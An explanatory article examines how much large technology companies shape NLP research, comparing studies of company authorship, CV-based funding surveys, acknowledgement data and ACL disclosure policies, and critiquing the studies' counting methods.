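# Big Tech in NLP research: authorship, funding and citations

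## Why researchers began to count company influence on NLP

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that gets computers to work with human language, for example to translate it, answer questions in it or hold a conversation. Universities, governments and companies all do NLP research, and the companies' share has grown quickly since the late 2010s. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues tried to measure that growth. They searched 78,187 NLP papers for authors who work at large technology companies, read the CVs of 681 researchers for company jobs, internships and grants, and compared citations. They found that the share of papers with at least one company author rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022.

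The study has seven authors, from universities and research institutes in Canada, Germany and France. They organised it around five questions: how large the industry presence is and who makes it up, where it is, what the companies work on, whom they work with, and how often other researchers cite the results. They state that they do not mean to debate whether the presence does good or harm, and they describe counting as a first step towards discussing whether to do anything about it. They close with two proposals, which a reader can reject while accepting the counts: a central database of financial ties between researchers and companies, and publicly controlled research infrastructure.

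### What a paper records about a company

Researchers can measure company influence on NLP because most of the field's papers are in one open archive, the ACL Anthology. It holds papers dating back to 1965 from the conferences, workshops and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, and related bodies. Conferences matter more here than in most sciences because computer scientists treat a conference paper as a finished publication. The main NLP conferences and journals, such as ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, are collectively called *ACL venues. NLP researchers also publish at general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which the Anthology does not cover, so counts based on it miss the papers companies publish there.

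The field has also grown. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, counted 715 different authors in the Anthology for 1980 and 17,829 for 2022, so raw totals would go up for almost any group. A rising share means that company involvement grew faster than the field.

A company's name can appear in two parts of a paper. Authors list their affiliations, the institutions they work for, beneath the title. A paper counts as company-affiliated if at least one author lists a company, even if that author is one Google engineer among nine university authors. Authors thank their funders in the acknowledgements near the end, and a paper is company-funded if those funders include a company. Abdalla and colleagues, for instance, list the German academic exchange service, a German state ministry and the VW Foundation in their acknowledgements.

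A paper's affiliations and acknowledgements can show different ties to companies. A professor with a grant from Amazon normally lists only the university as an affiliation, and a student who interned at Meta the previous summer may not mention the internship anywhere. Few NLP authors report their funding in the acknowledgements, so Abdalla and colleagues took funding figures from CVs.

### The case for company money, and the case against

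The favourable view is that company money pays for extra researchers and equipment, and that companies bring problems academics would not have thought of. Abdalla and colleagues cite *Industry funding and university professors' research performance* (Gulbrandsen and Smeby, 2005) for the finding that industry funding is associated with more publications. Firms may, however, pick professors who already publish a lot. Abdalla and colleagues also cite *Industry Funding of University Research and Scientific Productivity* (Hottenrott and Thorwarth, 2010) for the claim that industry funding leads to more patents.

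Hottenrott and Thorwarth's findings are much less favourable to industry funding than that citation suggests. They followed 678 professors of science and engineering at 46 German universities. Professors who drew a larger share of their budget from industry published less in later years, and their publications were weaker. They did gain in applied work, where their patents attracted more citations. Hottenrott and Lawson (2012), in *Research Grants, Sources of Ideas and the Effects on Academic Research*, found that university departments that took research ideas from large firms published less over the next seven years and drew fewer citations per paper, while ideas from small and medium-sized firms had no such effect on publications. This older evidence supports a trade-off between academic and applied output more than a clear benefit. It also concerns German laboratories before deep learning,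 and how far it applies to NLP is unknown.

The best-known case against company influence is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which Mohamed Abdalla co-wrote three years before the NLP study. It compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking causes lung cancer, cigarette makers took out a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers and promised to cooperate with the people who safeguard public health. They then set up a council to fund independent scientists. The council paid for much good research, most of it on subjects other than the health effects of tobacco, and the companies could point to it in court as a sign of their generosity. Abdalla and Abdalla see a similar sequence in the late 2010s, when public opinion turned against the large technology companies and the companies began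 to pay for research on the ethics of AI.

In their account, a company can influence research without anyone plotting to suppress it. Professors have to bring in grants. If a company gives out many of those grants, applicants will lean towards questions the company likes, and its reviewers will favour proposals that share their idea of what the problem is. Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist who had said she would refuse Google's money, made the same point on a 2020 NeurIPS panel, according to VentureBeat. She said one person may manage to keep funding and research apart, but "in aggregate there's going to be an influence."

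Abdalla and Abdalla concede that the tobacco comparison is imperfect. Litigation made the cigarette makers' internal documents public, but nothing comparable exists for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla make no claim about those companies' intent. Technology has also done most people more good than cigarettes have, and its harms are harder to trace. In addition, critics often need a company's permission to examine its systems, which gives even them a conflict of interest.

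*The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) attributes the problem to academics' dependence on company resources. It argues that the celebrated AI advances of the 2010s came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, and that only a handful of companies had enough of both. Academics who want to work on modern AI must therefore go through those companies, which gives the companies a say in what outsiders can find out about them. Whittaker compares this to the US military's hold over American science during the Cold War, when dissenting researchers were penalized.

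The two arguments have different practical implications. Universities can turn down grants if those are the problem, but doing so achieves little if the problem is dependence on data and computing power, because a laboratory funded entirely by public money still needs the companies' machines and models. Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025) combine the two arguments in *Irresponsible AI* and add that company researchers help run the field's institutions. Seven of the twelve NeurIPS board members in 2025 had corporate affiliations.

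### The first counts

To support their argument, Abdalla and Abdalla listed the 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and searched their websites and CVs for funding from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from one of the companies. When they also counted company support during graduate or postdoctoral training, and past jobs or internships at the companies, the figure rose to 125 of 148 (84%).

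The main weakness of the 52% figure is that 118 professors' websites gave too little information to show whether they had ever received company grants. The true share could be anywhere from 29%, if none of them had, to 73%, if all of them had. The count also treats a single award from long ago the same as steady support, and its four elite universities cannot represent the rest, as the authors acknowledge. They also emphasise that 58% of the professors who had published on AI ethics (19 of 33) had received company grants or awards, but their data show the same percentage for professors working on AI of any kind (48 of 83). The count therefore provides no evidence that companies favour ethicists when they award grants.

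*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) is a much larger study, covering 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. It examines the effect of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, on which institutions publish. In 2012 a neural network trained on graphics processors unexpectedly won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and the method spread through AI research within a few years. Ten of the 57 conferences were in AI, and the other 47 covered subjects that deep learning had barely touched, such as software engineering.

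Ahmed and Wahed used the 47 other conferences as a comparison. They modelled how publication at those conferences changed over time and how closely each AI conference had followed those changes before 2012. From this they projected how many papers a given group, such as large technology firms, would have published at each AI conference without the 2012 surprise. The estimated effect is the actual number minus the projected one, averaged over the AI conferences and the years from 2012 on.

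They ran the calculation twice. In the main version, a group gets full credit for any paper with at least one author from that group. In the other, each paper is worth one point, split equally among its authors, and the share of an author with two employers is divided between those employers.

| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year, full credit | Change, shared credit |
|---|---|---|
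| 46 technology firms on the Fortune Global 500 list | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

Large firms and top universities gained while lower-ranked universities lost ground, however papers are counted, but the firms' gain halves when credit for joint papers is shared. Most of the new company papers were written with universities. Across firms of all kinds, papers with a university partner rose by about 41 per conference per year, and papers by firms alone rose by about 8. The counting method matters for the NLP study too, because Abdalla and colleagues also give a company full credit for a paper if just one of its authors works there.

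The effect disappeared when Ahmed and Wahed applied the method to software engineering conferences or set the date of deep learning's unexpected rise to 2009, which supports the design. Their explanation for the effect is less certain. They call the gap between large firms and lower-ranked universities a "compute divide", meaning a divide in computing power, and show from the wording of papers that large firms publish more on deep learning than universities do. But they also describe how the same firms hired away scarce specialists and held private datasets. Deep learning made computing power, specialists and data more valuable at the same time, so the design can show that the arrival of deep learning changed who publishes, but it cannot separate the effect of computing power from that of staff and data.

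Only two of the ten AI conferences, ACL and EMNLP, are NLP conferences. Abdalla and colleagues said their own work narrowed the focus to NLP and widened the coverage to everything in the ACL Anthology.

Counting papers also captures only part of company influence, because much current research starts from a model that somebody else has built. Model building is far more concentrated than publishing. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's HAI institute, companies working without academic partners produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%. Academia produced one on its own, and five came from collaborations between the two. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95. These figures fit Whittaker's argument rather well, but they cover only prominent models, which the research group Epoch AI picks by hand for advancing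 the state of the art, for historical importance or for heavy citation.

### What NLP researchers think

The NLP Community Metasurvey, run in May and June 2022, asked NLP researchers for their opinions of company influence, which Abdalla and colleagues had not done. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. Among respondents who took a side, 74% agreed that private firms have too much influence in guiding the trajectory of the field. The figure was 82% among academics and 58% among people in industry. Of all respondents, 82% expected the most widely cited papers of the next ten years to come more from industry than from academia. Together, these answers suggest that many respondents do not equate citations with value.

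Michael and colleagues set out to survey active researchers, defined as people with at least two papers at *ACL venues in the previous three years. They received 480 complete responses. The published results use the 327 from people who met the definition, about 5% of the 6,323 who were eligible by their count. The organisers recruited through the ACL's mailing list, Twitter, Slack, WeChat, flyers at the ACL 2022 conference in Dublin, and personal emails to 568 senior authors. They promised a $10 charity donation for each response.

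The survey's respondents were not a random sample. Twitter brought in 37% of them. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the ACL's members, while researchers in China made up 3% of respondents and 9% of members. Academics outnumbered industry researchers by more than three to one, but if the two groups had been equal in size, about 70% would still have agreed that firms have too much influence. The low response rate is a bigger concern, because people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

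The survey also asked respondents to guess what percentage of others would agree with each statement. For both statements about industry, their guesses were more than 15 percentage points too low. Michael and colleagues suggest that the overrepresentation of academics among respondents may partly explain the gap.

Gururaja and colleagues heard some of the reasons behind such poll answers in long interviews with 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. About two thirds were academics, and most worked at Western institutions. Many felt that universities were losing the ability to build large systems, and one feared that "we are building an upper class of AI". Others complained that companies had become secretive about their methods, while some trusted that clever people would find cheaper ones. The interviewees at large technology companies said they were short of computing power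 too.

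## How many papers have company authors

Abdalla and colleagues got their 14% figure for 2022 from the automatic count, a computer search for the names of large technology companies among the affiliations in NLP papers. They began with the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus (S2ORC), which holds machine-readable text from more than 110 million research papers, including everything in the ACL Anthology. They extracted the authors' affiliations and the acknowledgements from each NLP paper, then matched these extracts to the Anthology's records to identify each paper's conference, workshop or journal.

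The researchers took the 100 largest technology firms by market value from a New York Stock Exchange list, as it stood on 15 October 2022. They preferred a ready-made list so that others could reuse it and to avoid unconsciously picking companies that suited their expectations.

Affiliation lines are hard to match to companies because old papers contain scanning errors, authors misspell names, and one company may go by several names. The researchers therefore searched for common aliases, such as Facebook for Meta, and used fuzzy matching, which accepts words that are off by a character or so. Each company counts once per paper, so a paper with five Google authors counts the same as a paper with one.

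### What the automatic count found

The share of company-affiliated papers was 1.5% in 1995. The study's headline figure of 180% growth comes from the later rise from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. Because those two percentages are rounded, the actual growth could be anywhere from about 145% to 220% on that account alone.

The share of papers with company authors rose most at the largest conferences. At ACL, it rose from 5% in 2013–2015 to 20% in 2019–2021. At EMNLP, it rose from 3% to about 25%.

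Of the 100 companies, 45 appear in the Anthology. Microsoft leads with 12%, followed by IBM (8%), Google's parent Alphabet (7%), Meta and Amazon (5% each), and Alibaba and Tencent (3% each). A footnote describes these as shares of all papers, but that cannot be right, because they add up to 43% and Microsoft's 12% is more than double the 2017 share for all 100 companies combined. They may be shares of company-affiliated papers instead. The ranking is still informative, but the percentages are too unclear to rely on.

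The number of papers from Baidu, Meta and Salesforce grew especially fast. Microsoft published on all 15 of the most common topics, while Salesforce concentrated on dialogue systems and Alphabet on machine translation. The strongest company–university collaborations included IBM with Melbourne, Alphabet with Carnegie Mellon, Meta with Johns Hopkins, Salesforce with Nanyang Technological University, and Microsoft with the University of Washington.

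### Where the automatic count can err

The number of affiliations in the study looks worryingly low. Abdalla and colleagues extracted 23,606 author affiliations from 78,187 papers, fewer than one for every three papers. If that total includes every affiliation they found, about 70% or more of the papers yielded none. The total may instead count only distinct affiliations, but it would still look low, because Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, extracted 25,581 distinct affiliation strings from only 20,549 papers at two AI conferences.

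A paper with no readable affiliation is counted as having no company authors, which lowers the measured company share. Abdalla and colleagues warn that scanning errors and typos are worse in older publications, so some of the growth since 1995 may reflect cleaner files. This matters less after 2017, when papers were already digital from the start.

The CV study, the other half of the research, suggests that the automatic count is too low. For each long or short paper at ACL 2022, the researchers drew one author at random and looked that person up. About 30% of the authors they analysed worked for a company, so at least about 30% of those papers should be company-affiliated. The share would be higher if the draw missed company authors on other papers. The automatic count gave 20% for ACL in the three preceding years. The comparison is rough because the CV study included companies of any size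 and recorded people's current jobs, which some may have taken after writing the paper.

The company list also has gaps. The authors acknowledge that it omits OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Huawei is probably a larger omission. It is privately owned, so it has no market value to rank, and it is not among the 36 companies in the study's citation table. Yet Yamauchi and Katsurai place it among the ten companies with the most papers co-authored with universities at the two conferences they studied.

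The company list dates from 2022, so it also fits recent papers better than those from 1995. AT&T and Xerox both ran well-known language laboratories in the 1990s, but neither appears in the citation table, which includes companies with an h-index as low as 1. If the search left them out, the 1.5% figure for 1995 is too low and the increase since then is overstated.

Fuzzy matching could also cause the opposite error, counting other institutions as companies. The study's appendix describes a tolerance of fewer than two wrong characters, but the search pattern printed there for Meta allows two. Two changes turn "meta" into "data", and "fair", the name of Meta's AI laboratory, into "main". Under that pattern, a university's data science department or an institute in Frankfurt am Main could be counted as Meta. But the researchers probably did not run the pattern exactly as printed. They date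 Meta's first paper to 2008, and a search that loose would almost certainly have found "data" or "main" in affiliations from earlier decades.

The automatic count's country figures are more doubtful. It places 5% of company affiliations in Mexico, more than in either Germany or the UK, but Mexico is not among the top five countries for company authors in the CV study. The software that assigned locations to affiliations may have misread some of them.

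### A count that includes every company

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked for authors from for-profit companies of any size. They downloaded 66,924 papers from the ACL's own conferences, journals and workshops, and extracted the affiliations with GROBID, a program that picks out the parts of a scientific PDF. They discarded 8,237 items, which left 58,687. Of the discarded items, 3,687 were papers with missing or garbled affiliations, and some were whole proceedings volumes or badly converted files.

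To label the affiliations, they wrote lists of identifying words and revised them as they inspected the results. "GmbH", "Ltd" and brand names such as OpenAI marked a company, while "University" and the names of research institutes marked a non-company. They treated doubtful cases as non-companies. The lists covered 99.62% of affiliations, but this figure doesn't measure how many labels were correct. Short patterns could produce false matches, as "meta" could in the automatic count. For example, "corp" also begins "corpus", a common word in the names of language research groups, so those groups could be mislabelled as companies unless the search required whole words.

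The study found at least one company author on 16,226 papers, or 27.65%. About nine in ten of these also had an author from outside industry, while the other 1,574 had company authors alone. The yearly share fell at first, stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, and peaked at 36% in 2022. In 2024 it was still more than a third.

| | Abdalla and colleagues | Bosten and Kleinberg |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 78,187, from 1965 to 2022 | 58,687, from 2000 to 2024 |
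| Companies | 100 largest technology firms on a 2022 list | Any for-profit company |
| Venues | Whole ACL Anthology | The ACL's own venues |
| Papers without a readable affiliation | Kept, as papers without company authors | Dropped |
| Company share in 2017 | 5% | Below 25% |
| Company share in 2022 | 14% | 36% |

The two counts for 2022, 14% and 36%, differ partly because of timing. Abdalla and colleagues downloaded S2ORC in August 2022 and the Anthology records in October, before EMNLP, the conference with the highest company share, took place in December. Bosten and Kleinberg have 1,813 EMNLP papers for that year, about a third of their 2022 total. Adding the same proportion of EMNLP papers to the automatic count, with its own EMNLP company share of one in four, would raise 14% to roughly 18%, which still leaves most of the gap.

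The company share also depends on which venues are counted. The Anthology includes many workshops, as well as COLING and LREC, two large conferences that Bosten and Kleinberg left out. In their data, 35% of EMNLP papers and 32% of ACL papers have company authors, compared with 18% of workshop papers, so a collection with more workshops will show a lower company share.

But the two counts also disagree about single conferences, where the mix of venues cannot be the reason. Bosten and Kleinberg's 32% for ACL is an average over 25 years, including many years of low company involvement, yet it far exceeds the automatic count's 20% for 2019–2021. The likely causes are the longer list of companies and the treatment of missing affiliations. If missing affiliations explained the whole 2022 gap, Abdalla and colleagues would have had readable affiliations for only about 39% of that year's papers (14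 divided by 36). This is possible, given their total of 23,606 affiliations. Neither paper contains enough detail to divide the gap between the two causes.

Bosten and Kleinberg's figure is probably more accurate for the main conferences, since the CV study also suggests a share of 30% or more at ACL. The 14% figure is better read as a minimum for the largest technology companies across the whole Anthology.

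### How fast the share grew

The two counts differ even more on growth. In Bosten and Kleinberg's count, the share rose from below 25% in 2017 to 36% in 2022, a relative increase of at least 44%. To match the automatic count's 180% increase, their 2017 figure would have to be about 13%. That seems unlikely, because it would be below their average for 2000–2017. Their totals imply an average of about 14% for those years even if every later year matched the peak, and a higher average if some later years were below it.

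In percentage points, the increases are closer, at 9 in the automatic count and at least 11 in the other. This would make sense if the largest technology companies accounted for most of the increase while the presence of other companies stayed fairly steady. The 180% growth figure is for the firms on the 2022 list, and it exaggerates how quickly company authorship grew in NLP as a whole.

Bosten and Kleinberg's trend has a problem because their data covers workshops unevenly. Their appendix lists 1,161 workshop papers for 2017 but only 189 for 2022 and 17 for 2021. NLP workshops did not collapse in those years, so the collection must have missed most of them. Workshop papers make up 46% of the 2017 data and 4% of the 2022 data, and workshops have the lowest company share of any venue in their table.

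If every venue had kept its 25-year average share, the change in the mix of papers would by itself have raised the total from about 24% in 2017 to 31% in 2022. This rough estimate overstates the effect, since EMNLP's average is high partly because most of its papers are recent. Still, a good part of the rise in their overall figure may come from the missing workshops. Individual conferences provide better evidence of growth. Bosten and Kleinberg report stark increases at EMNLP from 2016 onwards, and ACL's share quadruples in six years in the automatic count.

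### Whether the share is still rising

Bosten and Kleinberg's figures stop rising after 2022, and at general AI conferences the peak came earlier. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) studied 56,800 papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS between 2014 and 2024. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify papers with at least one industry author. Its labels were about 96% accurate on 160 papers that they also labelled by hand. Among papers reporting experiments, the share with company authors peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined notably, though it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014.

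Yamauchi and Katsurai found a similar decline at AAAI and IJCAI using a different method. They matched affiliations to a public register of research organisations and had people check 1,842 difficult names. The share of papers written jointly by companies and universities was flat until 2017, rose from 2018 to 2020 or 2021, and then fell through 2023. Both conferences are also among the five that Coakley and colleagues studied, so the agreement mainly shows that the language model did not produce the decline by mistake.

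The company share of papers can fall even if companies publish as many papers as before. Coakley and colleagues write that companies now publish fewer, but they plot a percentage, and the five conferences grew from 6,616 papers in 2021 to 12,026 in 2024. Given that growth, the number of company papers would have fallen only if the company share had dropped by more than about 45% of its 2021 level. They suggest that companies may have grown reluctant to publish work close to their products, but rapid growth in academic research could also explain the lower share.

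NLP researchers also increasingly publish at venues outside the Anthology, so counts based on it miss those papers. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) followed 4,181 established authors who had written at least three NLP papers between 2015 and 2020 and were still active afterwards. Until 2020, about 80% of their papers appeared at *ACL venues, which Jurgens defines to include workshops and LREC. By 2025, the figure had fallen to 63%. The share at general machine-learning venues rose from about 4% to 31% over the decade to 2025.

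Newcomers have also become less likely to publish mainly at *ACL venues. Among authors whose first NLP paper as first author came out in 2019, 84% placed most of their first three such papers at *ACL venues, compared with 74% of those who started in 2024.

Jurgens used a language model to identify NLP papers in any venue from their titles and abstracts. About a quarter of the 63,132 papers it identified from 2010 to 2026 came from outside the *ACL venues. The true fraction is somewhat smaller, because about one in five of the machine-learning conference papers it labeled as NLP were not. But the papers outside the *ACL venues include some of the most important company work. OpenAI presented GPT-3 at NeurIPS, and Microsoft researchers presented LoRA, a widely used method for adapting language models efficiently, at ICLR.

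Jurgens did not separate company authors from academics, so nobody can yet say which group is leaving faster. If company authors are, their share of the Anthology could fall while their share of NLP research stayed the same. Coakley and colleagues' results are weak evidence against this, since company papers do not seem to be taking over the conferences that NLP researchers are moving to. But those conferences cover all of machine learning, so a rise in company NLP papers could easily go unnoticed.

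Some companies hardly publish papers at all. In July 2026 John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues posted a preprint on AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper") describes the results in *China Science Daily* (许, 2026). The researchers searched for papers and preprints by 317 unicorns and counted those with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. They found 2,077, and more than half of the companies had none. In 2025 the unicorns accounted for one in every thousand AI papers. OpenAI alone received nearly 40% of the citations in the collection, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

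This makes the omission of OpenAI and Hugging Face from the 2022 list seem a less serious counting error. Adding them would probably have changed the 14% very little, though the preprint leaves out papers on which a start-up's staff were only middle authors. It also shows that counting papers is a poor way to measure what such companies contribute. Ioannidis and colleagues did not count the blog posts and technical reports in which many AI companies now announce their models. Commenting on the preprint, Mohamed Abdalla pointed to Google's 2017 paper on the architecture behind today's language models as a cautionary tale for companies. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody pays Google for it.

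## How much company money reaches researchers

Counts of company authors miss most grants to academics, so Abdalla and colleagues also read researchers' CVs and web pages.

### How the CV study worked

The researchers randomly picked one author from each ACL 2022 paper, never the same person twice, which gave them 701 people. Five of the researchers then searched for each person's website or CV, using the affiliation on the paper or a Google Scholar profile to tell apart people with the same name. European data protection law required the researchers to write to everyone on the list. Nine people withdrew, and the researchers dropped another 11 they couldn't reach by email, which left 681.

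For each person, they recorded PhD year, country, job title, any current company employer, past company jobs, internships, and company grants or awards. Someone with several papers at the conference had several chances to be selected, so the sample leans towards prolific authors, who may well have more grants than the average researcher.

Web pages often leave things out, so the annotators had to separate "No" from "Unknown". They were told to consider what a person of that rank would normally list. A professor with 20 years' experience has almost certainly won some grant, so if the page mentions no grants, the entry is "Unknown". If it lists grants but none from a company, the entry is "No". A student with a full CV and no grants section also gets a "No", because students rarely win grants. The percentages leave out the unknowns, so they describe only people with enough information online.

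This rule probably raises the faculty figure. A professor can be marked "Yes" based on one line in a short biography about a Google research award, but marking one "No" requires a list of grants. A professor with a very short web page is therefore counted in the percentage only if they have company money.

### What the CVs showed

| | US | China | Europe | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who worked for a company | 35% | 31% | 19% | 30% |
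| Faculty who had ever received company funding | 72% | 69% | 38% | 66% |
| Students with a company scholarship or internship | 81% | 75% | 65% | 74% |

Of the authors who worked for a company, 17% were at Microsoft, 10% at Alphabet, 8% at Meta, and 6% each at Amazon and Tencent. More than half worked at other companies.

Alphabet gave 18% of the grants that the annotators found, followed by IBM (11%), Microsoft (8%) and Amazon (7%). The annotators counted grants but did not record their amounts, so a small one-off award counts as much as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory.

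European students have company ties much more often than European faculty do, and the gap is far larger than in the US or China. Abdalla and colleagues say this could reflect changing attitudes among younger Europeans or a growing dependence on company money. They add that one conference cannot confirm a trend, and that today's students may not take company grants as professors. The two rows of the table also measure different things. An internship is a job that a student in Paris can take in California, while a professor's grants depend partly on what other funding is available at home.

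### How far to trust the figures

To check the annotators' reliability, a co-author who had taken no part in the annotation relabelled 20 of the people. The two sets of labels agreed on whether someone had company grants for 17 of the 20 (85%). Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement is wide, from about 62% to 97%.

The check on grants may have covered only 13 people rather than 20. Agreement was 85%, and it fell to 54% when a match required exactly the same list of companies. No whole number of people out of 20 gives 54%, but 7 out of 13 does, and 11 out of 13 gives 85%. If the check covered only 13 people, the interval for the 85% figure widens to roughly 55% to 98%.

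Most disagreements arose because one annotator found information where the other put "Unknown". This may be partly because search engines ordered the results differently for different annotators. Missing information is less worrying than crediting people with grants they never had, but another team would have calculated the 66% from a somewhat different set of professors.

Abdalla and colleagues do not say how many professors that set contained. Students made up 37% of the sample and company employees 30%, so about a third, or some 225 people, were faculty, postdocs and everyone else. Europeans were probably a small part of the faculty, because the overall figure of 66% is close to the American and Chinese figures. The European figure of 38% may therefore be based on 40 people or fewer. With 40 people, chance could shift that figure by 15 percentage points either way. Even a European figure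 of 53% would be well below the American 72%, so the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Missing CVs could affect the 66% figure more than chance. Abdalla and colleagues point out that people with many company ties may choose not to publish their CVs or grants, which would make the figure too low, or that people with few ties may do so, which would make it too high. They do not report how many professors were "Unknown" for grants. In the Grey Hoodie Project, the earlier study of four elite universities, 44% were. If the proportion was the same here, the true share of faculty with company funding could be from 37% to 81%.

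The study covers one conference in one year, so it cannot show whether company funding is growing. Its only comparison over time is about employment. Abdalla and colleagues report a "10% increase" in company-affiliated authors compared with an ACL review survey from 2019, but do not make clear whether they mean percent or percentage points.

The annotators also did not look at company gifts to departments or universities, although a professor without company grants may still feel some pressure if a company funds the department. They left out government and military funding, which can steer research too, and conference sponsorship. The ACL has a separate policy on sponsors, who get no say over papers, invited speakers or awards and mostly pay into a general fund.

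### What authors declare on their papers

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for company funding disclosed in the papers themselves. They used Scopus, a publication database that takes funders' names mainly from acknowledgements. Their main dataset holds 49,811 papers from 2018 to 2022, from ten conferences in five fields of AI, with ACL and EMNLP representing NLP. Terry Ruas and Jan Philip Wahle worked on both this study and the 2023 one.

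The researchers collected 78,333 funder names from the conference papers and from papers within two citation links of them. One person went through the 4,206 most frequent names and marked a funder as a company if it was neither public nor non-profit. This gave 382 names, which the researchers reduced to 216 companies by merging variants such as "AWS" and "Amazon Research". Software then searched the rarer names for close matches to the 216 and found another 2,754.

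So a company of any size could count, despite the "Big Tech" in the title. The names the annotator checked by hand account for 74% of all funding mentions, so the list should include the main funders. It will miss a company that funded only a few papers and does not share a name with one of the 216.

The share of company-funded papers rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Over 2018–2022, it was about 10% for the five fields combined and 11% for NLP, the highest of the five. About half of all papers had only public or non-profit funders, and about 40% named no funder.

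Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that the share fell after 2020 because companies were cutting costs and releasing more of their work as preprints or on their own websites. They cannot test either explanation with their data. Company authorship at general AI conferences peaked around the same time, so the fall may be part of a decline that extends beyond NLP.

These figures are a minimum, as Gnewuch and Ruas say, because authors sometimes forget or omit their funders. Google's own researchers would also seldom thank Google for their salaries in the acknowledgements, so a paper written entirely inside the company probably counts as unfunded, and the 11% mostly measures what companies give to outside researchers.

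### Why 66% of professors and 11% of papers can both be right

The CV study counts professors who have received company money at any point in their careers, while Gnewuch and Ruas count the company money that authors declare on each paper. If 100 professors had each written 60 papers, and 66 of them had each had one company grant that paid for ten papers, two thirds of the professors would have received company money, but only 660 of their 6,000 papers, or 11%, would have a company funder to declare. This arithmetic is only an illustration, because real papers have several authors, many of them students or company employees.

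Authors also fail to declare funding. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) estimated how much is missing from public records in a neighbouring field. They studied 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and compared the CVs of academics who had edited such articles with public records of funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. Published funding statements and the companies' lists of awards covered only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

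That percentage is imprecise (the range is 5% to 25%), and journal editors are more senior than most researchers. But if NLP is at all similar, acknowledgements include only a small part of the company money listed on CVs.

### Proposals for disclosure, and the current rules

Abdalla and colleagues propose a central database modelled on ORCID, which gives each researcher a permanent identification number and a profile. A complete register would remove the guesswork about missing CVs. But if researchers filled it in themselves, those who leave company grants off their websites could leave them off the register too, so companies would probably have to report the grants as well. Privacy is another obstacle, since the CV study had to let people opt out of a private list of 701 names.

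Bosten and Kleinberg propose a smaller change, a statement or checkbox on the submission form where authors declare and describe any conflicts of interest. They note that the same researchers already do this when they submit to journals. They define a conflict of interest as an interest that tends to make someone's judgement less reliable, whether or not the person acts on it, so declaring one would not be an admission of bias.

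The *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024), last revised in September 2025, requires authors to disclose relevant affiliations and relationships when they submit a paper. These disclosures are confidential, so readers don't see them.

The policy also relies on a definition of conflict of interest that has little to do with funding. Under the ACL's conference rules, updated in July 2026, people have a conflict with a paper if, for example, they work at the same institution as one of its authors or have collaborated with one in the past five years. A final clause covers anything else that could bias them in evaluating the paper. These rules determine who may review or accept the paper, but do not address an author who takes a company's money and then tests its model.

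Most papers for the main ACL conferences go through a shared reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review. Since October 2026, it has required every author to have a full profile on the reviewing website OpenReview, with an ORCID number, a history of affiliations and any conflicts of interest. This resembles the proposed register, except that authors do not have to list their grants.

Authors must also complete ACL Rolling Review's checklist on responsible research. It covers limitations, risks, data, computing, human participants and any help from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, but not who paid for the work. The completed checklists now appear with accepted papers, so adding a question about funding would come close to what Bosten and Kleinberg want.

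Authors may name their funders in the acknowledgements, but the ethics policy does not require it. ACL Rolling Review tells them to leave grants out until the final version because a grant can reveal who wrote an anonymous submission. Reviewers therefore judge a paper without being told who funded it.

*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined 73,922 checklist answers from EMNLP 2025 and found logical contradictions in 6% of the checklists. It also found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. Adding a question about funding to the form might still help, because it has a more definite answer than one about risks and authors might treat it more carefully.

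Journal disclosures can miss company ties, though. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found such ties in 42% of the 227 social media research articles whose authors had declared no competing interests. They defined a tie broadly, to include having worked with a company's employees in the previous three to five years, depending on the journal. Some authors may not have thought that worth declaring.

Companies can influence which views gain ground by choosing whom to fund, even if every researcher declares the money. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that funding helps researchers whose honest views already suit an industry to publish and win promotion, which helps spread those views.

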